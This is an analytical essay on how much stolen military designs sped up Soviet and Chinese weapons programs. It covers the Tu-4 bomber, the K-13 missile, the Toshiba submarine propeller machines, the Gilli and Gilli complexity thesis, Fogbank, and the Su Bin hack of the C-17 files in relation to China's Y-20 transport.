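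Samolet 64 might also have failed, as ambitious bombers often do. The air force would then have waited for the Tu-16, a jet that entered service in 1954, and the theft would have saved about five years. The saving may be even larger, since the Tu-16's builders had learned modern manufacturing on the Tu-4. An estimate of two to five years seems fair for the bomber itself. The Tu-4 could not attack the United States and return, so even with the theft the Soviet Union got a weaker capability than Stalin had wanted.

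Stories that the copyists mindlessly reproduced every flaw are partly true. The copyists did reproduce a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact interior paint. Kerber told the magazine's author in 1991 that copying such details protected the team from the secret police, who could treat any visible change as disobedience. Stalin had a better reason for insisting on a copy, because altering one part would force changes in adjacent parts, and every change would take time.

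### The missile in the rice field

The Sidewinder is a small American missile that homes in on the heat of an aircraft's engine. It entered US Navy service in 1956, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* credits it with the world's first guided-missile kill, when a Taiwanese fighter shot down a Chinese MiG-17 in 1958. In the same fighting, one Sidewinder hit a Chinese aircraft without exploding, and the pilot landed with it stuck in the airframe. Others came down on Chinese territory, one in the mud of a rice field. *K-13 / R-3 / R-13 AAM*, a thread on an aviation forum, reports that the Chinese recovered almost all the parts of three missiles. China shared the parts with Moscow, though it delayed handing over the heat-seeking head for a while.

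The main Soviet accounts trace the K-13 to the Chinese specimens of the Sidewinder. Stig Wennerström, a Swedish colonel who spied for the Soviet Union, also passed on information about the missile, which he knew from Sweden's purchase of it. A rival account credits the copy to him instead.

In November 1958 the Soviet government ordered a copy from the bureau of Ivan Toropov, who had reproduced the B-29's gun controls. Missilery.info, a Russian reference site, dates the first test launches to March 1959 and the start of mass production to February 1960. The improved production version, the K-13A, formally entered service on 2 March 1962. It worked well enough in combat that in 1966, its first year in Vietnam, North Vietnamese pilots shot down 16 American aircraft with 46 of these missiles.

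Toropov's engineers could not copy two of the Sidewinder's most important parts, the solid-fuel motor and the heat-seeking head. Soviet industry could not make the motor, so they fitted a less effective one of their own. Two rival institutes each designed a head based on the American one, and the bureau chose one of them. The production missile also took 22 seconds to start up, twice as long as the Sidewinder, because a slower start made it easier to manufacture.

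The Sidewinder's lasting benefit to Soviet engineers was in missile design. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer at the Vympel missile bureau, called it "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" and said that it changed how his colleagues approached later missiles. Toropov's own experimental missiles had been larger, more complicated and much less reliable. The Sidewinder, for example, had small toothed wheels on its tail fins. The air spins these wheels so that they act as gyroscopes and stop the missile from rolling, without a separate control system. An engineer could quickly understand this mechanism by examining one, even if he might never have thought of it himself.

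Missilery.info says the find sped up work on a Soviet missile of the same class, but doesn't say by how many years. Later members of the K-13 family allow a rough comparison, because designers built one of them without an American example. The dates below come from the forum thread, except for the date of the November 1958 order.

| Missile | American example | Work ordered | In service | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
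| K-13A, heat-seeking | Sidewinders from China | November 1958 | March 1962 | 3 years 3 months |
| K-13R, radar-guided | none | October 1962 | September 1967 | 4 years 11 months |
| K-13M, improved heat-seeking | later Sidewinders captured in Vietnam | November 1967 | January 1974 | 6 years 1 month |

The first two rows alone suggest that having an American missile to study saved about a year and a half. The comparison is rough, since the K-13R also had to wait for a new aircraft radar and its designers had to solve a guidance problem that the heat-seeking version avoided. The K-13M, in the third row, further weakens the estimate. Its designers had captured missiles to study and still took six years, perhaps because they kept adding features from newer American models. The Chinese find may plausibly have saved two or three years, given how poor the bureau's own designs were, but the Soviet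 Union still fielded its version four to six years after the US Navy.

### Propellers and the machines to cut them

A submarine's propeller makes noise that can reveal the submarine, partly because bubbles form and collapse around the blades. Very smooth and precisely shaped blades can turn faster before bubbles form. The National Interest's *Russia Can Thank Its Spies for the Victor III Submarine* quotes Ira Dyer, an acoustics expert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said in 1987 that for a long time the Soviets had not seemed to "give a damn" about the noise.

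John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow with relatives and a friend for nearly twenty years until his arrest in 1985. The ring mainly supplied keys to coded messages, from which Soviet admirals could learn how easily the Americans were tracking their submarines. It also helped them learn how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). But cutting such propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviet Union could make.

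King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections arranged to buy the machines. In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half owned by the electronics firm Toshiba, agreed to supply four for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed over 220 tonnes, moved its cutting tools along nine axes at once and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. A second deal in 1983 added four smaller machines for $10.7 million. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, provided the software and the computers that controlled the cutting.

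The Western allies banned sales of such equipment to the Soviet bloc, so both firms described it to their governments as something simpler. Two of the large machines were in a Leningrad shipyard by December 1983, and the four smaller ones were working by late 1984. The sale included specialists to install the computers and a five-year service agreement, so the Soviets also bought some of the tacit knowledge that no one could have got from Walker's papers.

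In 1987 the affair became public and a political fight broke out in Washington. Critics of Toshiba alleged that its machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter. Their estimates of the damage to the US Navy ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the real figure. Toshiba, which faced a ban on its American sales, answered that its staff had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union when installing the company's own in 1983. An American official replied in *Toshiba*, a Los Angeles Times news report on the dispute, that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in".

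The dates do not fully support that official's claim. The Victor III, a noticeably quieter submarine than its predecessors, entered service in the late 1970s, before Toshiba signed the contract. The Akula, which alarmed Western navies most, was launched in 1984. Its designers must have settled its machinery and hull, which affect noise as much as the propeller does, years earlier. But shipyards fit propellers late, so the new machines could have cut the Akulas' propellers, and better propellers would have made the submarines quieter. In *The Third Battle*, a history of submarine warfare, Cote treats the whole period from 1980 to 1990 as one of "acoustic parity" between the two navies, which fits a gradual improvement better than a sudden one after 1983.

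The U.S. Naval Institute (1989) cited official US Navy statements that the Akula submarine's low noise had come ten years earlier than expected. Those ten years measure the error in the American forecast, as with the CIA's predicted date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, so they don't show how much time the Soviets saved through the Walker spy ring or Toshiba's machine tool sales.

Most of the people making these claims also had political or budgetary aims. In *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer who worked on the affair wrote that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's evidence to argue for sharp increases in submarine funding, while some in Congress used it against Japan. The criminal trial didn't settle anything about submarines either. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine over later deliveries of parts and software because the three-year time limit for prosecuting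 the export of the machines themselves had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

The machines probably let Leningrad produce good propellers sooner than Soviet toolmakers alone would have allowed. How much sooner depends on when those toolmakers, or the French machines, would have reached the same accuracy, which no public source settles. But the case shows that the stolen propeller methods were of little use to the Soviet navy until it could buy the equipment needed to use them.

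### What the Soviet accounts say

Most Soviet collection was less dramatic than this. The Military-Industrial Commission, a state body known by its Russian initials VPK, drew up the lists of what spies should collect. The West learned the details from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell. In 1981 and 1982 he gave the French several thousand pages of secret papers, including the commission's reports. The 1985 American white paper, which the CIA prepared and the Office of the Secretary of Defense published, has similar figures.

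For 1980, the commission counted 3,617 requests for Western documents or equipment. The spies met 1,085 of them, or 30 percent, within the year, and 3,396 Soviet research projects were said to have benefited. That average of about three projects per request met is believable, since several institutes could read the same document, but it also suggests that a project could be counted even if it gained little. The white paper gives a higher number of projects, over 5,000 a year in the early 1980s.

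The ministries for aviation and for the defence industry, which gained the most from the program, claimed to have saved almost half a billion roubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980. The white paper equated that with $800 million of American research and more than 100,000 person-years of work. The F-18 radar documents alone accounted for 35 million roubles of the claimed savings.

These person-years measure labor, not how much sooner a weapon was ready. The five years claimed for the F-18 radar is one of the few large savings in these accounts that refers to a schedule.

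The forms may overstate how useful the stolen material was. The spies wanted credit for their work, and the institutes that judged the material wanted more of it, which they were unlikely to get if they called last year's documents useless. But some institutes also had a reason to understate its value, since a research director who reported that a stolen file had replaced his own work might lose part of his budget.

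The counts of requests are more reliable than the estimated savings. An agency trying to look good would not report that it had failed to meet 70 percent of the designers' requests, and a clerk can check whether a document has arrived. The rouble figures depend on a guess about what the research would have cost at home and on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have done all of it. Some projects probably existed only because a stolen document had suggested them.

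### A check from East Germany

Glitz and Meyersson's 2020 study is the best source that does not rely on spies' assessments of their own work. It uses economic statistics to measure how secrets collected by the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, affected the productivity gap with West Germany.

Spies might have sent more material to industries that were about to improve anyway. To account for this, Glitz and Meyersson also looked at material from informants who were already in place, since the Stasi had not recruited them in response to an industry's latest needs. They still found gains, but an effect of 13.3 percent on relative productivity was too small to rescue the economy.

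The study covers civilian industry, so its 13.3 percent figure should not be applied to weapons. A factory that makes office machines or chemicals can gain from a stolen process without waiting for an engine, a radar and a test flight. The finding that espionage crowded out domestic research may apply better to weapons, since Tupolev's bureau also stopped work on Samolet 64 once it had a B-29 to copy. Relying on stolen knowledge made sense for a country that needed results quickly, but it left East German firms more dependent on further espionage.

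## The argument that modern weapons cannot be copied from stolen files

Tupolev's engineers took three to four years to turn captured B-29s into a useful bomber, and Toropov's took a little over three to field a copy of the Sidewinder. In a 2019 article in International Security, Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have since become so complex that a rival can no longer copy one so easily, even with the designs.

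Gilli and Gilli think copying weapons has become harder, because weapons have more and finer parts, because a copyist needs a larger and more specialised industry, and because much of the knowledge is tacit and divided among thousands of people. They dispute the "advantage of backwardness", an idea from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. It holds that a latecomer can use the leader's research for free, avoid the designs that failed and spend what it saves on improvements. Many scholars of international relations assumed this. Kenneth Waltz, one of the best known, wrote that the weapons of rival powers come to "look much the same all over the world". Later writers added that globalisation and hacking must make copying easier still.

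### More parts, and more ways for them to clash

In the 1930s a combat aircraft had hundreds of components. By the 1950s it had tens of thousands, and by the 2010s about 300,000. Each new part can interfere with others, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 500 parts has about 125,000 pairs of parts, while one with 300,000 parts has about 45 billion.

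This overstates the difficulty, because engineers divide an aircraft into units so that parts such as a wheel bolt and the radar don't affect each other. Gilli and Gilli answer that the subsystems of a modern fighter are too tightly connected to separate cleanly. When Franz-Stefan Gady interviewed the brothers for The Diplomat in March 2019, Mauro Gilli gave the example of a perfectly made component that may corrode because its metal reacts electrically with the metal of the part next to it.

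The part counts are also rough. The B-29 that Tupolev's engineers took apart in 1945 had about 105,000 parts, more than Gilli and Gilli give for combat aircraft of the 1950s. A heavy bomber is bigger than a fighter, and people count parts differently, so complexity may have grown more slowly than their figures indicate.

Software has grown even faster. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the F-35 has 5.6 million. *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) uses 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example error rate. At that rate, the F-4's code would contain about six defects and the F-35's about 33,000, and testers would have to find the dangerous ones.

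But software is also the part of a fighter that a thief can copy most completely. Source code is codified knowledge, and a complete copy includes the corrections that the original programmers made. However, engineers write flight software for one particular airframe, with its own computers and sensors. A thief with a different aircraft can't simply install the stolen code, though his programmers can learn from it how someone else solved the problem.

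### Factories that can make only one kind of thing

For much of the industrial age, a country could convert its civilian factories to make weapons. Makers of bicycles and sewing machines used much the same machine tools as car makers, and in the First World War car makers began producing aircraft and tanks. Rolls-Royce started work on aircraft engines and within a year was delivering the Eagle, which was very reliable.

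Gilli and Gilli argue that copying weapons from stolen files no longer works, because the skills and equipment needed for advanced weapons have few civilian uses. On a stealth aircraft, three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the protection against radar. The skin of the SR-71, a spy plane that flew at three times the speed of sound, heated to more than 600°F (about 315°C), so Lockheed had to develop special fuel, sealants, paint and wiring for it. Shipyard workers take six to eight years to come within 10 percent of their best productivity. The Soviet navy likewise had American propeller methods but lacked machines accurate enough to apply them.

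Japan is the argument's most telling example, because it did not have to steal anything. It had the world's leading electronics industry and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. It then built its own fighter, the F-2, based on the American F-16C. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

This part of the argument applies less well to China, which has spent decades building an aircraft industry. China assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence, bought Western machinery and formed joint ventures with foreign aerospace firms.

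### Knowledge that no one person holds

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs could describe the main parts of the plutonium bomb by himself. Gilli and Gilli doubt that any defector could do the same for a modern fighter. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, and more than 6,000 have worked on the F-35. A single F-35 engineer could pass on only a fraction of what the whole group knows.

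Much of the knowledge needed to build modern weapons is not written down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one version of a part will be easier to make than another, without being able to explain why. Computers do not remove the need for such judgement. During the development of the F/A-18 fighter, computer models failed to predict one problem with the aircraft and gave little help in solving it, so the manufacturer had to rely on long ground and flight tests.

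Mauro Gilli told Gady that stolen files may also be out of date, contain instructions that baffle outsiders, or leave out how to join the parts or produce the materials. He listed small, easily missed mistakes that could cause a catastrophe, such as rinsing new welds in water with too much chloroform.

Gilli and Gilli quote Ashton Carter, a former US Secretary of Defense, who wrote with colleagues that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". This is true of hacking, but Gilli and Gilli report that China has also recruited former engineers from Western aerospace firms. Tacit knowledge can also be written down over time. Nineteenth-century manufacturers turned much of craftsmen's skill into written procedures, and the Ford Motor Company later allowed its production methods to be published. Andrea Gilli accepts that 3D printing might make some components easier to copy for the same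 reason, though not whole engines or radars.

### What happened with Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, an American submarine warhead. Gilli and Gilli write that the US Navy repeatedly failed to reproduce it and succeeded only after ten years and more than $90 million. A country working from stolen files should have even more trouble than the country that invented the material.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, supports part of this. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the civilian agency that looks after American warheads, had the trouble, not the Navy. The NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost everyone who knew the process had left. It had also dismantled the factory, except for a small pilot plant.

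But GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, and only $22 million went on fixing production. The agency spent another $23 million on a substitute material and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. The first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, one year late. GAO blamed the delay largely on bad management, since the new Fogbank factory had opened about a year behind schedule and the agency had cut short its experiments at the pilot plant. Gilli and Gilli also present the warning against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again" as GAO's conclusion from Fogbank, but it comes from the agency's own review of an earlier warhead, the W87.

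The NNSA denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank. In its answers in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it conceded only that retirements had complicated the work. The Center read the GAO report as evidence of mismanagement, not of missing expertise. The argument was also political because, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, people had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads.

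Better evidence for tacit knowledge comes from a Los Alamos laboratory article described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The agency rebuilt the process for making Fogbank from old records, but the new material was purer than the original, and the warhead needed the impurity. As with the length of the wire in Collins's laser, people working from documents missed a detail that mattered.

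The agency discovered the bad batches in March 2007, found and fixed the problem, and was making good Fogbank by the spring of 2008. It had made the problem a priority for its laboratories and factories, and it still had old warheads containing the original material. A thief with only the paperwork would probably have needed longer, though he would have been much worse off without it.

### Testing the theory on a battleship and a fighter

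Gilli and Gilli test their theory by comparing two attempts to catch up. One was Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought, which the British navy commissioned in 1906. The Dreadnought was a fast battleship with turbines and only heavy long-range guns. It had the firepower of two or three older battleships and made every existing fleet obsolete. Gilli and Gilli judge that Germany copied it in three to five years, although Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had only slightly more than a decade of experience building its own. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German naval program, had also worried about the cost of bigger ships and obstructed research on turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their target, against 2.45 percent of British ones.

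China had more money and more stolen data than Germany when it tried to match the F-22, the American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. Its military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017, it could buy a great deal of foreign technology, and its hackers took large amounts of American fighter data. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and the J-20 entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth and engines, and probably in electronics. China had not matched its rival after about twenty years, while Germany had done so within five. They conclude that the growing complexity of weapons has outweighed China's advantages.

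The comparison is weak because the two countries started from different positions. German heavy industry was already among the best in the world, although Gilli and Gilli describe both countries as having relatively low absorptive capacity. Krupp's 6-inch armour plate gave about as much protection as 8-inch British plate, and German chemists made better propellant for the guns. China's experience of building fighters was limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Some of the difference between five years and twenty must come from how far behind China started.

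Germany also made little use of British secrets. Its naval yards had known about the idea of an all-big-gun battleship since 1903 but kept designing obsolete ships until late 1905. German industry caught up mainly by its own efforts, so the case offers almost no evidence of how much stolen designs help. Together, the two cases suggest that catching up takes longer now than it did then, but they don't show whether theft speeds it up.

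Gilli and Gilli cite a 2017 US Air Force study which found that restarting F-22 production, six years after it had ended, would alone cost $10 billion. This shows how quickly a country can lose the ability to build something it designed itself, although the figure measures cost, not delay. They also estimate that China saved only 14 to 20 percent on each J-20 compared with an F-22, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30 percent.

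### What the critics say

The brothers told Gady that most objections to their argument came from political scientists, and that the most common was that a state will find a way if it wants something badly enough. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argued that China may do better than the Soviet Union, which never matched American technology, because China's technology is growing as rapidly as its economy. Mauro Gilli replied that some skills take years of practice no matter what a government wants or spends, and pointed to China's long struggle with jet engines.

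Michael Horowitz, one of the scholars whom Gilli and Gilli criticise, had written that copying specific technologies is not difficult and had warned that military technology could become "lootable" as it draws more on commercial products. He and Shahryar Pasandideh responded to the article later in 2019, in an exchange in International Security (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019, *Correspondence*). The disagreement depends partly on the weapon. A country can build a simple drone largely from commercially available parts, but the coating of a stealth fighter is not for sale. Gilli and Gilli describe some missiles as comparatively cheap and unsophisticated, so their argument is strongest for fighters and submarines.

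Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military affairs, wrote in The Diplomat that the argument could overturn the usual belief that military technology spreads fairly smoothly among great powers. But he objected that China, although behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of everyone else, and that being second may be good enough.

Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* that a second-best stealth aircraft may be worth little, because radars keep improving and a small flaw can make the aircraft detectable. They also pointed out that stealth has spread slowly. A Soviet physicist published the theory of reducing radar reflections in 1962, and Russia and China could study an American F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. Yet thirty years after the first stealth aircraft entered service, no other country had one as good as the American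 ones.

This is a good reply if China's opponent is the US Air Force, but even a flawed stealth fighter is a large advantage against a neighbour that has none. The slow spread of stealth may also suggest that stolen data helps. Many countries could read the 1962 paper, but the country with the biggest hacking campaign came second in developing stealth fighters. Because it had also spent far more than most, this is weak evidence of how much the stolen data was worth, but it gives little reason to think the data was useless.

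Farley argues more broadly that China does not need the best technology. Its main achievement, according to *Acquisitions…*, has been to recombine Western and Russian technology, perhaps half a generation old, into more lethal weapons, above all missiles. A RAND study for the US Air Force likewise distinguishes cases where China copied foreign aerospace technology from cases where it innovated or chose not to compete. If Chinese planners cared more about getting a useful fighter than about matching the F-22, falling short of the F-22 was a smaller failure than Gilli and Gilli suggest.

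Other scholars of espionage are closer to Gilli and Gilli's view. Lindsay and Cheung (2015), in *From Exploitation to Innovation*, divide the path from theft to advantage into acquiring the data, absorbing it and applying it in competition, and argue that inefficiency at any stage can erode the data's value. If each stage preserved half the value, only an eighth would remain at the end. The Belfer Center's *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, a policy brief by Jon Lindsay, describes some causes of this inefficiency, including too much information and offices that do not share it. Lindsay wrote that China struggles to gain an advantage even from data it obtained legally, and that absorption is especially hard for advanced fighters and similar products. Still, an eighth of the value of a very large theft may be worth having, and both works were written before the J-20 entered service.

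### Parity and acceleration

Parity means that a country has matched its rival's weapon. A theft can speed up a program that still falls short of parity, and a country can also reach parity even if nothing sped up its program.

Whether a rival has matched a weapon doesn't show how much time stolen data saved it. Suppose experts score fighters for quality and give the F-22 a score of 100. With the help of stolen data, a rival fields a fighter that scores 80 in 2017, which it would otherwise have done in 2027. The theft saved it ten years, though it has not reached parity. Another country also steals data and fields a fighter that scores 100, but it would have done so in the same year anyway. That country has reached parity, but the theft saved it no time.

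Gilli and Gilli's evidence is nearly all about parity. When they discuss time, they note that the American and Chinese programs each took about twenty years from start to entering service, and they treat this as a sign that China gained little. But the time China saved depends on how long it would have taken without the stolen data, not on the American schedule, and they do not estimate that. An industry with so little experience of modern fighters might have needed thirty years on its own, or only twenty-one, so the theft and other foreign help might have saved about ten years or about one.

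Gilli and Gilli have stated their conclusion in stronger and weaker forms. According to the summary on the Belfer Center's page for their article, imitation "no longer saves time or money". They are more careful in the article itself, where they call the savings limited and deny that China is destined to fail. Their main claim there is that a rising power cannot catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time. Mauro Gilli conceded more in his interview with Gady, where he said that it is "much better" to have foreign designs than not to have them. The evidence supports the article's more careful claim but not the summary, which would be true only if stolen designs had saved no time or money.

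### Claims that later events can check

Gilli and Gilli described the state of Chinese technology in enough detail for later events to prove them right or wrong.

| Claim in 2018 or 2019 | What would count against it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| No country has fielded a fighter like the F-22 or a bomber like the B-2 | China or Russia fields one of similar quality | The Diplomat |
| Chinese fighter engines are one to two generations behind, with poor prospects of catching up soon | J-20s in regular service with a Chinese engine that can sustain supersonic flight efficiently | Gilli and Gilli |
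| The J-20's stealth suffers from design flaws that later work can improve only marginally | Good evidence that later J-20s are much harder to detect | Gilli and Gilli |
| China has probably not mastered the J-20's most difficult software, which combines data from its sensors | J-20s that reliably do this in exercises or combat | Gilli and Gilli |
| China's carrier fighter, the J-15, can take off with only half its fuel or four missiles | A Chinese carrier fighter that takes off with a full load | Gilli and Gilli |
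| The CH-7 stealth drone, which China displayed as a mockup in 2018, will not be ready any time soon | The drone enters service within a few years | Gilli and Gilli |

The software claim was the most speculative. Gilli and Gilli had little information about Chinese sensors and reasoned from reported problems with the J-20's flight controls. In *Does China's J-20 Rival Other Stealth Fighters?*, CSIS, another Washington think tank, expected the aircraft's sensors to be comparable to the F-35's.

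Most of the claims have no deadline, so judging them depends on when China succeeds. A good Chinese engine in service by the early 2020s would count against "poor" near-term prospects, while one that arrived in 2035 would fit them well. Even an early success would not show that theft was the cause, because China had also spent about $22 billion on developing engines by 2015.

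## The Y-20 transport and the stolen C-17 files

The Xi'an Y-20, China's first home-built heavy transport jet, first flew on 26 January 2013 and entered service in July 2016. Three years before the first flight, hackers working with a businessman named Su Bin broke into Boeing's network and copied files on the C-17, the American transport that the Y-20 resembles. A transport needs neither a stealth coating nor software to combine its sensors' readings, so it avoids the hardest problems Gilli and Gilli describe. Stolen files should therefore have been more useful for the Y-20 than for a fighter.

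### How Su Bin and the hackers worked

Su was a Chinese citizen living in Canada. Kidwell, a historian for the US Air Force's investigators, writes in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government* that Su's company, Lode-Tech, had only a handful of employees and specialised in aircraft cable harnesses. Su admitted conspiring with two men in China from October 2008 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, signed in March 2016.

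Su chose the targets. In December 2009, for example, he e-mailed one of the men the names and positions of American executives. The man broke into company networks and sent Su lists of the files he could reach. Su marked the ones worth stealing, the man copied them, and Su translated some into Chinese.

In late January 2010, Su returned a 1,467-page list of C-17 files with 146 files and folders marked in yellow. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) argues that his choices kept the hacker from wasting time on files that nobody needed. Su was sorting the data, the first step in using it, before much of it had been stolen.

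The hackers were officers of the Chinese air force, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems Sentenced*. The three men addressed their reports to the Second Department of the General Staff, then China's military intelligence service. In July 2016 a judge sentenced Su to 46 months in prison.

### What they took from Boeing

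The hackers reported taking 65 gigabytes of C-17 data, in 630,000 files and 85,000 folders. The data included scans, drawings and technical details, according to Softpedia, which quotes the Justice Department's account of their report. In another message, quoted in *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network* (Lemos, 2014), one hacker wrote that they had first broken into Boeing's internal network in January 2010, after a few months' work.

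The totals come from the hackers themselves and do not appear in Su's plea agreement. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the FBI had matched a list in Su's e-mails to the files on Boeing's computers. The match proves that the hacker got into those computers, but it does not show how much he copied.

If the hackers did take 630,000 files, they may have had much of the C-17's design documentation. An FBI affidavit from June 2013, filed in another case as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit C to Defendant's Motion for Bail Pending Appeal* (2017), says the aircraft has 112,910 unique parts with about six documents each, including drawings, engineering notes and sign-offs. That makes roughly 677,000 documents. But 630,000 files totaling 65 gigabytes would average only about 100 kilobytes each, which is small for a detailed engineering drawing, and the stolen files also included maintenance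 manuals. Boeing kept the designs of individual parts and the blueprints showing how they fit together in separate databases, and no public evidence shows that the hackers reached both.

The files probably contained little about how to make the engines. Pratt & Whitney builds them, so Boeing did not need Pratt & Whitney's process sheets.

### What the hackers told their customers

The hackers put the cost of the C-17 operation at 2.7 million yuan, or $439,000, for about a year's work, according to MajorGeeks' *Chinese hacker nailed in theft from Boeing*. They told their superiors that the United States had spent $3.4 billion on research and development for the aircraft, nearly 8,000 times as much. The comparison overstates China's savings, because the American figure covers designing and testing an aircraft, and China still had to pay for most of that itself.

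Su had shown some of the C-17 files to experts in China, and he also told the hacker that nobody there had seen anything like them.

The group made larger claims about fighters, boasting that the stolen data would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders" (The Register, 2014). The FBI believed they had taken data on 32 American projects, including 220 megabytes on the F-22. According to Defense News' *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016), the F-22 and F-35 data came from other companies' networks.

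The fighter documents that prosecutors described in court covered less than the boast suggested. One was a training presentation of more than 140 pages on the launcher that ejects missiles from inside the F-22. The FBI recovered five photographed images of it. The engineer who wrote the presentation testified that a reader could reverse-engineer much of the launcher from its illustrations and descriptions. The other document was a flight test plan for the F-35, which Su translated in 2012. Lockheed Martin had spent about 60,000 hours on the original, completed in 2001. The plan would help a rival organise its own tests, but it does not explain how to build a stealth fighter.

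The hackers and Su had reasons to exaggerate. The hackers had received about $1 million for their team and equipment, according to Security Affairs, and Su wanted to sell the data. The FBI agent who wrote the criminal complaint warned that the hackers might have overstated the operation's success and scope. As with the Soviet commission's records, the file counts are more credible than the claimed benefits.

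American prosecutors valued seven stolen C-17 manuals at $1.5 million to $1.9 million, based on what it cost to write them, while a defence expert valued them at about $742,000. Neither estimate measures how much time China saved. Kidwell writes that the stolen data let China reverse-engineer many components and save "much time and money", but does not name any of the components or say how many years this saved.

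### Where the Y-20 stood in January 2010

China's government made large aircraft a national priority in February 2006, and formal work on the Y-20 began in June 2007 under the designer Tang Changhong. The program was already under way when an earthquake struck Sichuan in May 2008 and the United States sent relief supplies in two C-17s. The earthquake may have made the work more urgent, and the FBI affidavit cites a Wired article suggesting that it may have spurred the program.

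When the hackers entered Boeing's network, the Y-20 program was 31 months old and three years from its first flight. Its managers have not published the date of the design freeze, after which engineers stop making major changes, but it can be roughly estimated by working back from the first flight. A factory needs about two years to make the tools and parts for a first large aircraft and assemble it, so most of the structural drawings had to be ready by about the start of 2011. The designers had to settle the wing, the fuselage width and the choice of engine before they could draw the structure, and they probably did so by 2009.

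Many smaller choices were still open in January 2010. Engineers had to route the wiring and hydraulic lines, design the cargo locks and the ramp mechanism, plan the tests and write the manuals. The C-17 files could help with all of these. At least 19 of the 146 items Su marked had "test" or "testing" in their names, which would suit a program about to start testing, but Su may have picked them because he thought they would sell.

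An earlier theft could have influenced the larger choices. In 2008 American prosecutors accused Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, of taking papers on the C-17, the space shuttle and a rocket for China. His conviction rested on documents about the shuttle and the rocket, so the case provides little evidence about what Chinese transport designers knew.

The FBI agent who wrote the affidavit argued that China had developed the Y-20 so quickly that its builders would have needed vast numbers of part designs and blueprints. The program's speed is evidence of theft only if China could not have developed the plane that fast without stolen data. The agent assumed this and did not compare the Y-20 with other transports.

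### How alike the two aircraft are

The Y-20 is closer in size to the Il-76, a Soviet transport that China had flown since the early 1990s, than to the C-17. The figures below are approximate, and published figures for the Y-20 vary.

| | Y-20 (first version) | C-17 | Il-76MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 47 m | 53 m | 47 m |
| Wingspan | 45–50 m | 52 m | 50 m |
| Width of cargo hold | 4 m | 5.5 m | 3.4 m |
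| Maximum take-off weight | 220 tonnes | 265 tonnes | 190 tonnes |
| Maximum payload | 55–66 tonnes | 77 tonnes | 48 tonnes |
| Thrust of each of four engines | 12 tonnes | 18 tonnes | 12 tonnes |

The Y-20 looks more like the C-17 than like the Il-76, which has a glazed nose for a navigator. But much of the resemblance comes from features that suit any large military transport. A wing on top of the fuselage leaves the hold clear and keeps the engines away from stones on rough runways. A tailplane at the top of the fin stays clear of the disturbed air behind the wing. Bulges on the sides hold the main wheels, which allows a low, flat cargo floor. The Il-76 has all of these features, and so did the American C-141, which first flew in 1963.

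The differences are more informative. The C-17 lands on short runways partly by blowing engine exhaust over its flaps, and the Y-20 appears to have no such system. The Y-20 also lacks the C-17's upturned wingtips. Both have twelve main wheels, but the C-17 has two rows of three on each side, while the Y-20 has three rows of two, like the European A400M. The Y-20's much narrower hold matters most, because the design of nearly every fuselage frame and floor beam depends on the hold's width. Xi'an's engineers could not have used Boeing's fuselage drawings without redoing most of the calculations.

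The Y-20's designers could still have copied internal parts of the C-17, such as a cargo lock or a valve, without changing the aircraft's outline.

### Other sources of help

Russian engines were probably the most important outside help the Y-20 program received. The aircraft first flew with the D-30KP-2, the engine used on the Il-76. China ordered 55 of these engines in 2009 and 184 more in 2011, some of them for bombers. The D-30KP-2 was old and used a lot of fuel, but buying it meant the program didn't have to wait for the Chinese WS-20, which did not reach Y-20s in regular service until about 2023.

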